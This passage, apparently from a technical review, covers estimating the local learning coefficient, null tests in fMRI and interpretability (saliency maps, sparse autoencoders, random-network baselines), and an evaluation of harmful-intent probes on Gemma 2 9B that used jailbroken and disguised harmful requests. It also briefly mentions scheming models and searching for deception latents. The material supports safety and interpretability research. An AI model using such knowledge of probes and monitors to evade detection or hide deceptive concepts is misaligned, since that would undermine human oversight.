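The learning coefficient λ also measures how fast the volume of parameters with excess loss below t shrinks as t decreases. For the loss w⁴, these parameters lie within t^(1/4) of zero, so the volume is 2t^(1/4) and λ is the exponent, 1/4. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proves that a smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves λ the same. Such a change can alter curvature, which is a defect of curvature as a measure of simplicity. For the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have very different curvatures but the same λ.

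Different regions of parameter space can have different learning coefficients, and *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* describes the resulting trade-off between loss and coefficient. Suppose region A has an average loss 0.01 higher than region B, but a coefficient 5 lower. With n data points, A has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 5 log n, which holds up to about n = 4,170. Beyond that, the posterior moves to B. Researchers hope that sudden changes in real training have a similar explanation.

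### Estimating the coefficient around a trained network

Mathematicians can compute λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the *local learning coefficient*, which is λ for the neighbourhood of the trained parameters w\*. They sample parameters near w\* from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The second term pulls the samples towards w\*, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The factor β is 1/log n, which weakens the influence of the data. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,400.

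The samples come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step computes the gradient on a random batch of data and changes the parameters by

−(ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + random noise with variance ε,

where ε is the step size. The researcher discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest, and computes

estimate = nβ × (average loss − L(w\*)).

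With a million data points, an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. The rescaling works because samples can spread further around a flatter minimum before their loss rises. For a loss of w⁴ without the pull, the average loss is exactly 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is ¼, compared with ½ for w². Bayesian influence functions use the same kind of sampling.

### Where the theorems stop

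Watanabe's theorem for this estimator applies in the limit of infinite data. The next table shows what a perfect sampler would return for four simple losses with finite data, ignoring the pull and data noise.

| Loss | Learning coefficient | Estimate, a million points | Estimate, ten billion points |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| w₁²w₂², weights between −1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
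| w⁴ + 0.0001w² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

For the third loss, the estimate would reach 0.49 only with more than 10⁴⁴ data points.

The theorem also requires w\* to be a local minimum of the loss on the whole population of data, and no nearby minimum of equal loss can be more degenerate. Researchers often apply the estimator to networks in the middle of training, when it is doubtful that w\* is such a minimum. Other conditions restrict how the loss can vary, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfy one of them.

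The theory concerns a region with a definite edge, but the pull only makes distant parameters less likely, which creates another gap. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull and the bounded region give the same coefficient for suitable values of γ, but have not proved it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of local volume, calls the pull ad hoc.

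The sampler has no guarantee either. Convergence theorems for SGLD usually require that the gradient grow at most in proportion to distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, prove that this condition fails for *deep linear networks* that multiply the input by two or more matrices in turn. They also cite a theorem that a basic version of the sampler diverges when the gradient grows faster than this. For example, a gradient step on the loss w⁴ is proportional to w³, so from far enough away each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A short run that starts at the minimum may never get that far, but Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem why the sampler works in practice.

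The remaining condition is that learning is Bayesian. Using the free energy to predict which solution training will find depends heavily on this condition, but describing the loss around a given network does not, because λ is a property of that loss however the network got there. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to stages in gradient descent is a conjecture.

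*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) narrows this gap a little by showing that, at small learning rates, noisy gradient dynamics drift along a set of equally good solutions towards the more singular ones. The theory doesn't cover activation functions with kinks, such as the common ReLU. The drift could also cause problems for the estimator, because it may carry the samples away from the trained network to a more degenerate one.

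### Known answers in deep linear networks

Researchers can check estimates of the learning coefficient on deep linear networks, the smallest example being the two-weight network w₁w₂x, because Aoyagi derived a formula for the true values in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and tested between 54 and 100 at each size. Their estimates were close to the formula's values across the whole range, and stayed close when they used a minimum found by training instead of the exact solution.

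This was a strong result for a method with so many unproved steps, but the test had two weaknesses. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them, so the test compared its estimates with a lower bound. Lau and colleagues also tuned the sampler separately for each size. Their tuning guidelines came largely from their experience with deep linear networks, so a good result on those networks is weaker evidence that the guidelines work elsewhere.

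Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed the first weakness by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate exactly. They tested five samplers on the most degenerate solutions and on more typical ones. Every sampler could get the average right at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate for the most degenerate solutions, many of its runs diverged. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

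In a separate comparison on smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Calculating exact values for typical solutions is so demanding that they could only test networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, and nobody knows whether the bias persists in larger ones.

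Many users only need to know which of two networks has the larger coefficient, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often the estimates put pairs of networks in the right order. In the larger models, the adaptive samplers ordered pairs correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including some step sizes too small to give accurate values. This supports comparing estimates even when the values themselves are inaccurate.

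### Negative estimates and borrowed settings

An estimate of the learning coefficient can be negative, which is impossible for the true value. This happens when the sampler finds parameters with a lower loss than w\*, usually because training had not reached a minimum. With a million data points, samples that average just 0.0001 below the loss at w\* give an estimate of about −7. A negative estimate is an obvious warning, but if the sampler finds only a slightly better region, the estimate may be too low and still positive, which is harder to notice.

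If the step size is too small, the samples don't spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run fail. Lau and colleagues recommend checking that the loss has levelled off, and they use an acceptance test from another sampler to detect numerical errors.

The strength of the pull also matters. For a quadratic loss with curvature c in some direction, that direction contributes

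½ × nβc / (nβc + γ)

to the estimate. With a million data points and a curvature of 0.0001, it contributes 0.44 if γ is 1 and 0.21 if γ is 10. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 for difficult cases, so two careful users could get quite different totals for a network with many such directions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as sampling widely enough to capture the minimum's volume without including neighbouring minima. In a large network, nobody can see where one minimum ends and the next begins.

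*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) estimated the learning coefficient of one small network at 116.7 ± 2.2 after searching a grid of 25 settings, and at 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from a different network. The estimate for one block of the network was 147, higher than the tuned value for the whole network, so estimates for parts and wholes may not be comparable. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative whatever the settings.

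Researchers often retune even within one project. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which estimates the coefficient in transformers, treats n and β as adjustable settings along with γ. Under Watanabe's theorem, β can be any fixed multiple of 1/log n, because the multiple makes no difference in the limit of infinite data. With finite data, β affects how far the samples spread, so it can change the estimate.

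### Stages of training

So far, researchers have mainly used the estimator to follow one network through training with the settings held fixed. *Math for AI safety* describes sudden jumps in the estimate when a new piece of internal structure forms. In a small artificial model that Chen and colleagues studied in 2023, the loss fell in steps while the coefficient rose in steps.

Carroll summarises a 2024 study with Hoogland and others on *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They found that this ability develops in distinct stages, which they identified from the local geometry of the loss without knowing in advance what the model was learning. They also interpreted the stages, which is better evidence than a jump alone. A developer could use such a jump to choose which saved copies of a model to examine, but would need other tools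 to find out what had changed.

The estimate can also reveal differences that the training loss does not. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero, but those with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and removed the rare negative or divergent estimates by hand. Nobody knows the true coefficients of these networks, so the pattern shows that the estimate is informative but not that it is correct.

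### Are real networks close enough to singular?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that it explains these experiments, for two reasons. First, the theorem holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow, but real networks have so many parameters that reaching that limit might, in the worst case, require exponentially many data points. Second, the theorem needs exact singularities, and almost any small change to a loss removes them.

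The last row of the table illustrates the second objection. Adding 0.0001w² to w⁴ changes the true learning coefficient from 0.25 to 0.5, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. With a million data points, however, the estimate is still 0.25, which is a more useful description of the loss at that scale than the theorem's value of 0.5.

Vaintrob also gives two examples in which the theory's predictions fail for Bayesian learning itself. In one, a network learns modular addition, and a mean-field theory's prediction of the free energy matches experiments. The leading term of the free energy comes from a roughly fixed contribution per neuron, not from the neighbourhood of any singularity.

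The other example approximates a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The matrix's *singular values* measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Singular learning theory gives a clear prediction if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero, but in real networks most of them shrink gradually with no such gap. Vaintrob reports that the theory's prediction is then wrong even about the growth rate of the free energy, though the essay leaves out much of the calculation.

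Proponents had already acknowledged part of this. *DSLT 2* warns that statements about finite data need care, but argues that a singularity also shapes the loss at nearby points, where real networks end up. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) addresses the related belief that singularities stop mattering in very large networks. It compares two ways of training a wide three-layer network and finds that their learning curves differ however wide the network is. This result is a reason to keep studying singular structure in large networks, but it doesn't show that Watanabe's formula is accurate for a particular network and dataset.

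Vaintrob still values the experiments. In physics, the estimator's output corresponds to a heat capacity, which describes how a system's average energy changes with temperature. Researchers can measure a heat capacity without knowing what produces it. On this view, they can keep the measurements and drop the claim that singularities explain them, which seems the safer reading of the results so far.

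### Does a low coefficient mean a simple solution?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) questioned whether the theory explains why neural networks generalise. Lau and colleagues accept one of the objections, that it is circular to say networks tend to learn simple functions because they tend towards low learning coefficients, if "simple" just means having a low coefficient.

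They illustrate this with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and the output

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. By any ordinary standard f₁ is far simpler, but its coefficient is ½ and that of f₂ is only 1/16. Bayesian learning in this model would favour the lookup table. Lau and colleagues suspect that real networks are different because their parameters work more like a program's source code than like dials, but they present this as an intuition. So even if honesty is simpler than scheming by ordinary standards, it need not have the lower coefficient.

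In the discussion that followed, one proponent agreed that the theory does not yet explain what sets neural networks apart from other singular models, and conceded that introductory posts had led some readers to think it did. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that much of the disagreement arose because people want explanations that the theory does not currently cover. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly grants that gradient descent need not find the parameters that the posterior favours, but calls the theory a useful guide in experiments on how networks develop.

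### From deep linear networks to language models

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites the known-answer tests and a series of later experiments as support for using these methods on networks trained in the ordinary way. The tests do show that sampling can work with 100 million parameters, but the deep linear networks they use aren't very varied. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the learning coefficient of these networks always equals half the number of directions that lead away from the set of best solutions, while in other models it can be lower. Even the simple loss w⁴, which has one such direction and a coefficient of ¼ instead of ½, lies outside the benchmark.

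Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on attention heads in a small four-layer transformer language model. They had no known answers to compare against, so they could only check whether the estimates were stable. The adaptive sampler, RMSPropSGLD, gave consistent results over training and failed visibly when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD was inconsistent and could return plausible but inaccurate values without warning. The adaptive sampler's advantage therefore carried over from the benchmark, but stable estimates can still be consistently biased, as this sampler's were at typical solutions.

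Exact learning coefficients are becoming available for a wider range of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for the exact coefficient of any polynomial in two variables, which includes many shapes that deep linear networks lack. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact values for another kind of model and suggests running the SGLD estimator on it as future work. Until someone runs such tests on larger nonlinear networks, a developer has better grounds to trust a change in the estimate between two checkpoints than the value at either one, provided the change is measured with the same settings at both checkpoints and the measurement is repeated with other settings.

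## Brain scans, saliency maps and random networks: methods that found something where there was nothing

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large nonlinear network, so a biased estimate can go unnoticed. A null test avoids this problem by applying a method where there is nothing to find, so any finding is a mistake. Null tests have exposed faults in standard brain-imaging methods, in methods for explaining image classifiers, and in the usual evidence for a popular tool used to look for concepts inside language models.

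### A hundred thousand tests on one brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which researchers take as a sign of brain activity. They divide the brain scan into small boxes called *voxels* and run a statistical test on each one to see whether it responds to a task. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a typical experiment may involve more than 100,000 tests, and early studies commonly counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a signal at least that strong if the task has no effect. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about 100 active voxels in 100,000 tests.

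In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, a standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to respond. The result showed that researchers should correct for the number of tests, which this analysis had not done. In 2016, a much larger null test showed that one of the most common corrections often failed.

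### What cluster tests assume

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that this is far too strict for brain scans, because it treats voxels as independent when signals in neighbouring voxels tend to be correlated.

Many researchers use *cluster inference* instead. They first keep every voxel that passes a fairly lenient *cluster-defining threshold*, such as p = 0.01. They then report a group of adjacent voxels only if it is larger than chance would usually produce. The aim is a 5% *familywise error rate*, which is the probability of reporting at least one cluster when there is no real effect.

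The size of chance clusters depends on how smooth the noise is. If neighbouring voxels are strongly correlated, a random high value in one tends to come with high values around it, which makes a large cluster. Two of the main software packages, SPM and FSL, calculate the expected sizes from Gaussian random field theory. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, list what the theory needs. The smoothness has to be the same all over the brain, the cluster-defining threshold has to be strict enough, and the correlation between two voxels has to fall with their distance d as

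exp(−d²/2s²),

where s sets the smoothness. If s is 5 mm, the correlation should be 0.61 at 5 mm, 0.14 at 10 mm and only 0.0003 at 20 mm. A third package, AFNI, simulates noise instead of using the formula, but it makes the same assumptions about smoothness and the shape of the correlation.

### Imaginary tasks for people at rest

To test the packages, Eklund and colleagues used scans of 499 healthy volunteers in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, taken while they rested. They invented a schedule of tasks, analysed the scans as if the volunteers had followed it, and counted how often the software reported a response. They also drew two random groups from the same pool of volunteers and tested for a difference between them. The final version of the study, *Cluster failure* (2016), covers 3 million group analyses.

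*Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post by Nichols on the NISOx blog, reports that familywise error rates reached 50% or more, instead of 5%, with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.001, the rates were much lower but still almost always above 5%. The 2015 version, which used 396 volunteers, had found rates of up to 60%. It had also tested a popular informal rule that accepts any group of ten adjacent voxels with p-values below 0.001. With all but one of the software tools, between 50% and 90% of analyses using this rule produced at least one false cluster. Tests on single voxels had error rates of 5% or less.

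The measured correlations followed the assumed curve at short distances but exceeded it at long ones. This would explain why the lenient threshold did worst, since it produces large clusters, whose size depends on long-distance correlations. Smoothness also varied across the brain, and false clusters appeared most often where it was high.

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund and colleagues identify the shape of the correlations as the main reason cluster tests failed in SPM, FSL and AFNI. They also found a 15-year-old bug that made AFNI's tests too lenient, but it doesn't explain the failures in SPM and FSL. Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, collected headlines that blamed a software bug.

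### Permutation tests and the critics

A permutation test uses the data, rather than theory, to estimate how large clusters get by chance. To compare two groups, the software repeatedly shuffles who belongs to which group and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the original data counts as significant if it is larger than 95% of those. The shuffled data are as smooth as the original data, so the test doesn't need a formula for smoothness. In the two-group comparisons, this test kept the error rate at 5%. In one real experiment on word and object processing, a cluster had a p-value of 0.018 under the standard method and 0.249 under the permutation test.

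With only one group there are no labels to shuffle, so the test flips the sign of each person's result at random. This assumes that errors are symmetric around zero, and here the error rate sometimes exceeded 5%. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols traced the excess to artefacts, including signals from large veins, that happened to correlate with the imaginary task in many people, so the data were not truly null. The error rate returned to about 5% after they cleaned the scans with an automatic filter, retrained the filter for the Oulu scans, and tested for both increases and decreases in activity. The error rate of FSL's standard cluster test stayed inflated after the same cleaning.

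Critics had objected that the imaginary tasks were unrealistic, and that giving everyone the same schedule might produce a shared response. Eklund and colleagues added a design with two imaginary tasks and another with different timing for each person. Neither lowered the error rates. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans. The study had left this setting at its default, so the exact rates may not apply to studies that used other settings.

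FLAME1, a tool in FSL, often had error rates below 5% in the original test, but this was because of a property of resting scans that real experiments don't share. FLAME1 estimates how much the response varies between people and does not allow negative estimates. In resting scans the true variation is zero, so any error makes the estimate too high and the test too conservative. Eklund and colleagues then compared groups that had all done the same real task, so that there was a response but no difference between the groups. FLAME1's error rate was about the same as that of FSL's ordinary method.

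### From 40,000 studies to about 3,500

*Cluster failure* originally implied that its results called some 40,000 studies into question. Nichols later regretted the number, which was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature. The researchers asked the journal to change the text so that it referred to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. The journal at first declined because the change corrected an interpretation rather than a fact, but then agreed.

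Nichols also made a rough estimate of how many studies had used the worst setting:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The estimate multiplies the number of papers by the share with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those with a threshold of 0.01 or looser. Nichols rounds the result to 3,500 papers, while the 2018 paper puts it at about 2,500 out of 23,000. By the same method, about 13,000 papers had made no correction, which is the mistake the salmon scan illustrated.

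Even among the 3,500, a large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 might well still be significant under a better analysis. Eklund and colleagues recommend being most suspicious of clusters that only just reached significance, and of studies with no correction.

### Saliency maps on random networks

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's answer. Many methods build the map from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input. For a linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂).

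*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argued that a saliency map can help people debug a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. One of the paper's tests replaces the trained parameters with random ones, throughout the network or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The other compares the trained network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data.

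Guided backpropagation alters the gradients as it works back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for every method it tested that leaves the gradients unaltered, the maps changed when the network's parameters were randomized. One of these methods, *integrated gradients*, averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Once the last layer was random, its maps had almost no rank correlation with the originals.

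Such a large change is weaker evidence than it seems. The same study suggests that random parameters make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change for that reason alone. A method that ignored the network and returned random dots would also pass the test, because no two of its maps would match.

A saliency method can also fail the random-parameter test even if it isn't flawed. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, so their maps look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. Its experiments then used images with two objects and a label that depended on only one of them, so the correct region was known. On these images, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object,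 and their maps for a random network looked clearly different. The paper concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer one of these methods to the other. But nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so these results don't establish that either method is right on ordinary photographs.

There is also a theoretical limit. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises it, Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that no attribution method can have certain intuitively desirable properties all at once across broad classes of models. A function with a single input is enough to show how two reasonable demands can conflict. We might want an input's score to equal the change in output as the input goes from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1. We might also want a positive score to mean that raising the input slightly further would raise the output. The functions

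f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

both rise from 0 to 1, so the first demand gives the input a score of 1 in each case. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1, so raising the input further lowers g. Integrated gradients satisfies the first demand by design. A user who read its score as a prediction about small changes would be wrong about g, even though the method responds to random parameters as it should.

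### When sparse autoencoders would recover true features

Many interpretability researchers think that language models store more concepts than their activations have dimensions. On this view, an activation x is a mixture

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each *feature* f is a direction that stands for a concept, and nearly all the amounts a are zero at any one time. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to find these directions. Its encoder converts x into a long list z of mostly zero numbers, called *latents*. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. The standard version minimises

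‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the second term is the sum of the latents' absolute values and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Some newer versions limit the number of active latents directly.

*Dictionary learning*, the older mathematical study of this problem, gives conditions under which the true features are the only answer. Suppose every activation is an exact mixture of at most k features. If two different mixtures gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k features that equals zero. If every set of 2k features is linearly independent, this can't happen, and each activation has only one such decomposition. If the data also contain enough different combinations of features, the features themselves are unique apart from their order and scale.

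A unique answer is useful only if training finds it. Proofs that a practical algorithm will find it usually also require the features to be nearly perpendicular and to switch on more or less independently. Nobody can confirm these conditions for a language model without knowing its features.

Related concepts are likely to violate them. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and f₁ never appears without f₂, just as "poodle" implies "dog". Representing the mixture f₁ + f₂ with the two true features adds 2 to the sparsity term. A single latent pointing along f₁ + f₂ reconstructs the mixture equally well but adds only √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore favours a "poodle and dog" latent over the true "poodle" feature.

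*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. For one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match.

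In this test, mixtures of up to 50 features could be decomposed in only one way, because any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. The three designs therefore failed because of how they search for features, not because the data were ambiguous. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

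Earlier artificial tests had given better results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found nearly perfect recovery when the sparsity penalty was well chosen and there were enough latents. Korznikov and colleagues point out that such tests typically had only about two features per dimension, while theirs had 32.

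### Interpretable latents in random transformers

On real models, researchers often judge SAEs by automated interpretability scores. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to judge which highlighted words in other passages activated the latent, and the score is the AUROC of those judgments.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random parameters. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

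The method passed the control, which is the stricter null test. When a random network processes real text, its activations still contain patterns for an SAE to find, because the words themselves form sparse patterns. If x is a sparse mixture of word-related directions f₁, f₂ and so on, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives a mixture of Wf₁, Wf₂ and so on in the same amounts. An SAE can then find a latent for a single word, and a description such as "the word *river*" easily gets a high score. A high score is therefore evidence that the activations contain some pattern, but not that the model learned it.

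Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had missed: latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in the random models mostly still responded to one word or a few. The researchers say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They also cite two studies in which trained and random models were easier to tell apart, one on single-layer transformers and the other on chess-playing models. In their own tests, the gap was wider for the smaller Pythia models.

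### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. The table gives results on Gemma-2-2B with about 160 latents active at a time. The editing score measures how well changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others. The two columns come from different SAE designs.

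| Restriction during training | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions stay close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions stay random | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder directions stay random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The paper concludes that current measures can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Its most successful baseline, in the second row, is much less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could still have a component of up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so a latent could align far better with a real feature than a random direction would. The fully random decoders and encoders did clearly worse on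 both measures in the table.

The results are harder to dismiss for *sparse probing*, which picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other examples. An SAE with random decoder directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained SAE of that design. Random encoder directions gave 0.65, and guessing would give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. This is much like the problem in the salmon study, except that here the researcher reports only the best of 73,728 candidates.

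### Disagreement between seeds

If the recovery conditions held and training always found the best solution, two SAEs trained on the same activations would find the same features. But Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed changes, so at least one of these assumptions is false.

Latents that differ between runs can still be meaningful. If a model has more features than the SAE has latents, two runs could each find a different set of real features. Someone who only wants a useful description of the activations may not need a unique list. But a developer who searches one SAE for a latent related to deception and finds none can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because an SAE trained with a different seed might have one.

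Agreement between seeds would not settle the matter either. In the artificial tests, SAEs mainly recovered the most common features, so two runs could agree closely while missing the same rare ones.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for probes. In a version of BERT with random parameters, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper uses a randomised network as its comparison, instead of randomising the probe's labels as control tasks do. This comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

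The comparison can take a lot of computing time. If a trained network's score beats those of 19 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so training one for the original network and one for each copy would take about 240 hours for a single layer of a small model.

The paper calls this comparison "a very low bar" and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then ask whether the task is *identifiable*, meaning that only one explanation fits best, and report their uncertainty.

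Identifiability matters because a wrong or incomplete explanation can easily pass a comparison with random networks. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, each able to produce a behaviour without the other. A circuit containing either pathway alone would reproduce the behaviour and pass the comparison. But if a developer disabled only one pathway to stop the behaviour, the other would still produce it.

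## How much theory a safety tool needs

A sparse autoencoder can miss most of a model's true features and still help catch a harmful request. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such usefulness is enough to justify trusting a tool. Pragmatists judge a tool by whether it beats simpler methods at an important task. Their critics reply that nobody can check the results of the most important tasks, so someone has to understand why the tool works.

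The best-known statement of the pragmatic view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). It explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what language models compute internally, stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. One reason was the team's disappointing experience with SAEs.

### The harmful-intent task

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and mostly compared designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this a tactical mistake in hindsight. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew what reducing the error without eliminating it implied about what an SAE could do.

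Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, therefore tested SAEs in 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data because a probe limited to a few interpretable latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones.

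The harmful training requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers made the task harder by adding *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, to harmful requests. They also made some harmful requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set used different collections of requests, different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmful requests innocent. The training set had 4,046 examples and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850.

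The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar held-out examples and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

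The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar examples and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Someone who checked only familiar data would have thought the loss negligible.

SAEs helped clean the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful requests were all instructions. The researchers removed such clues before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAEs too. Broader and cleaner training data probably helps explain why this probe transferred better than those of Wang and colleagues. However, an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't show that a threshold set on familiar data would still work on unfamiliar data.

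Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one task is weak evidence about a whole method. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. They were more worried that several groups had found few clear wins when using SAEs for probing, unlearning and steering. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAE probes beat the baselines only occasionally. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

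Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour. They also found a flaw in the usual interpretability score, which averages over all latents equally. An SAE could get an excellent score if most of its latents represented particular word pairs, even if the reconstruction came from a few thousand latents that nobody can interpret. The team recommends weighting each latent by how often it is active.

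### Proxy tasks

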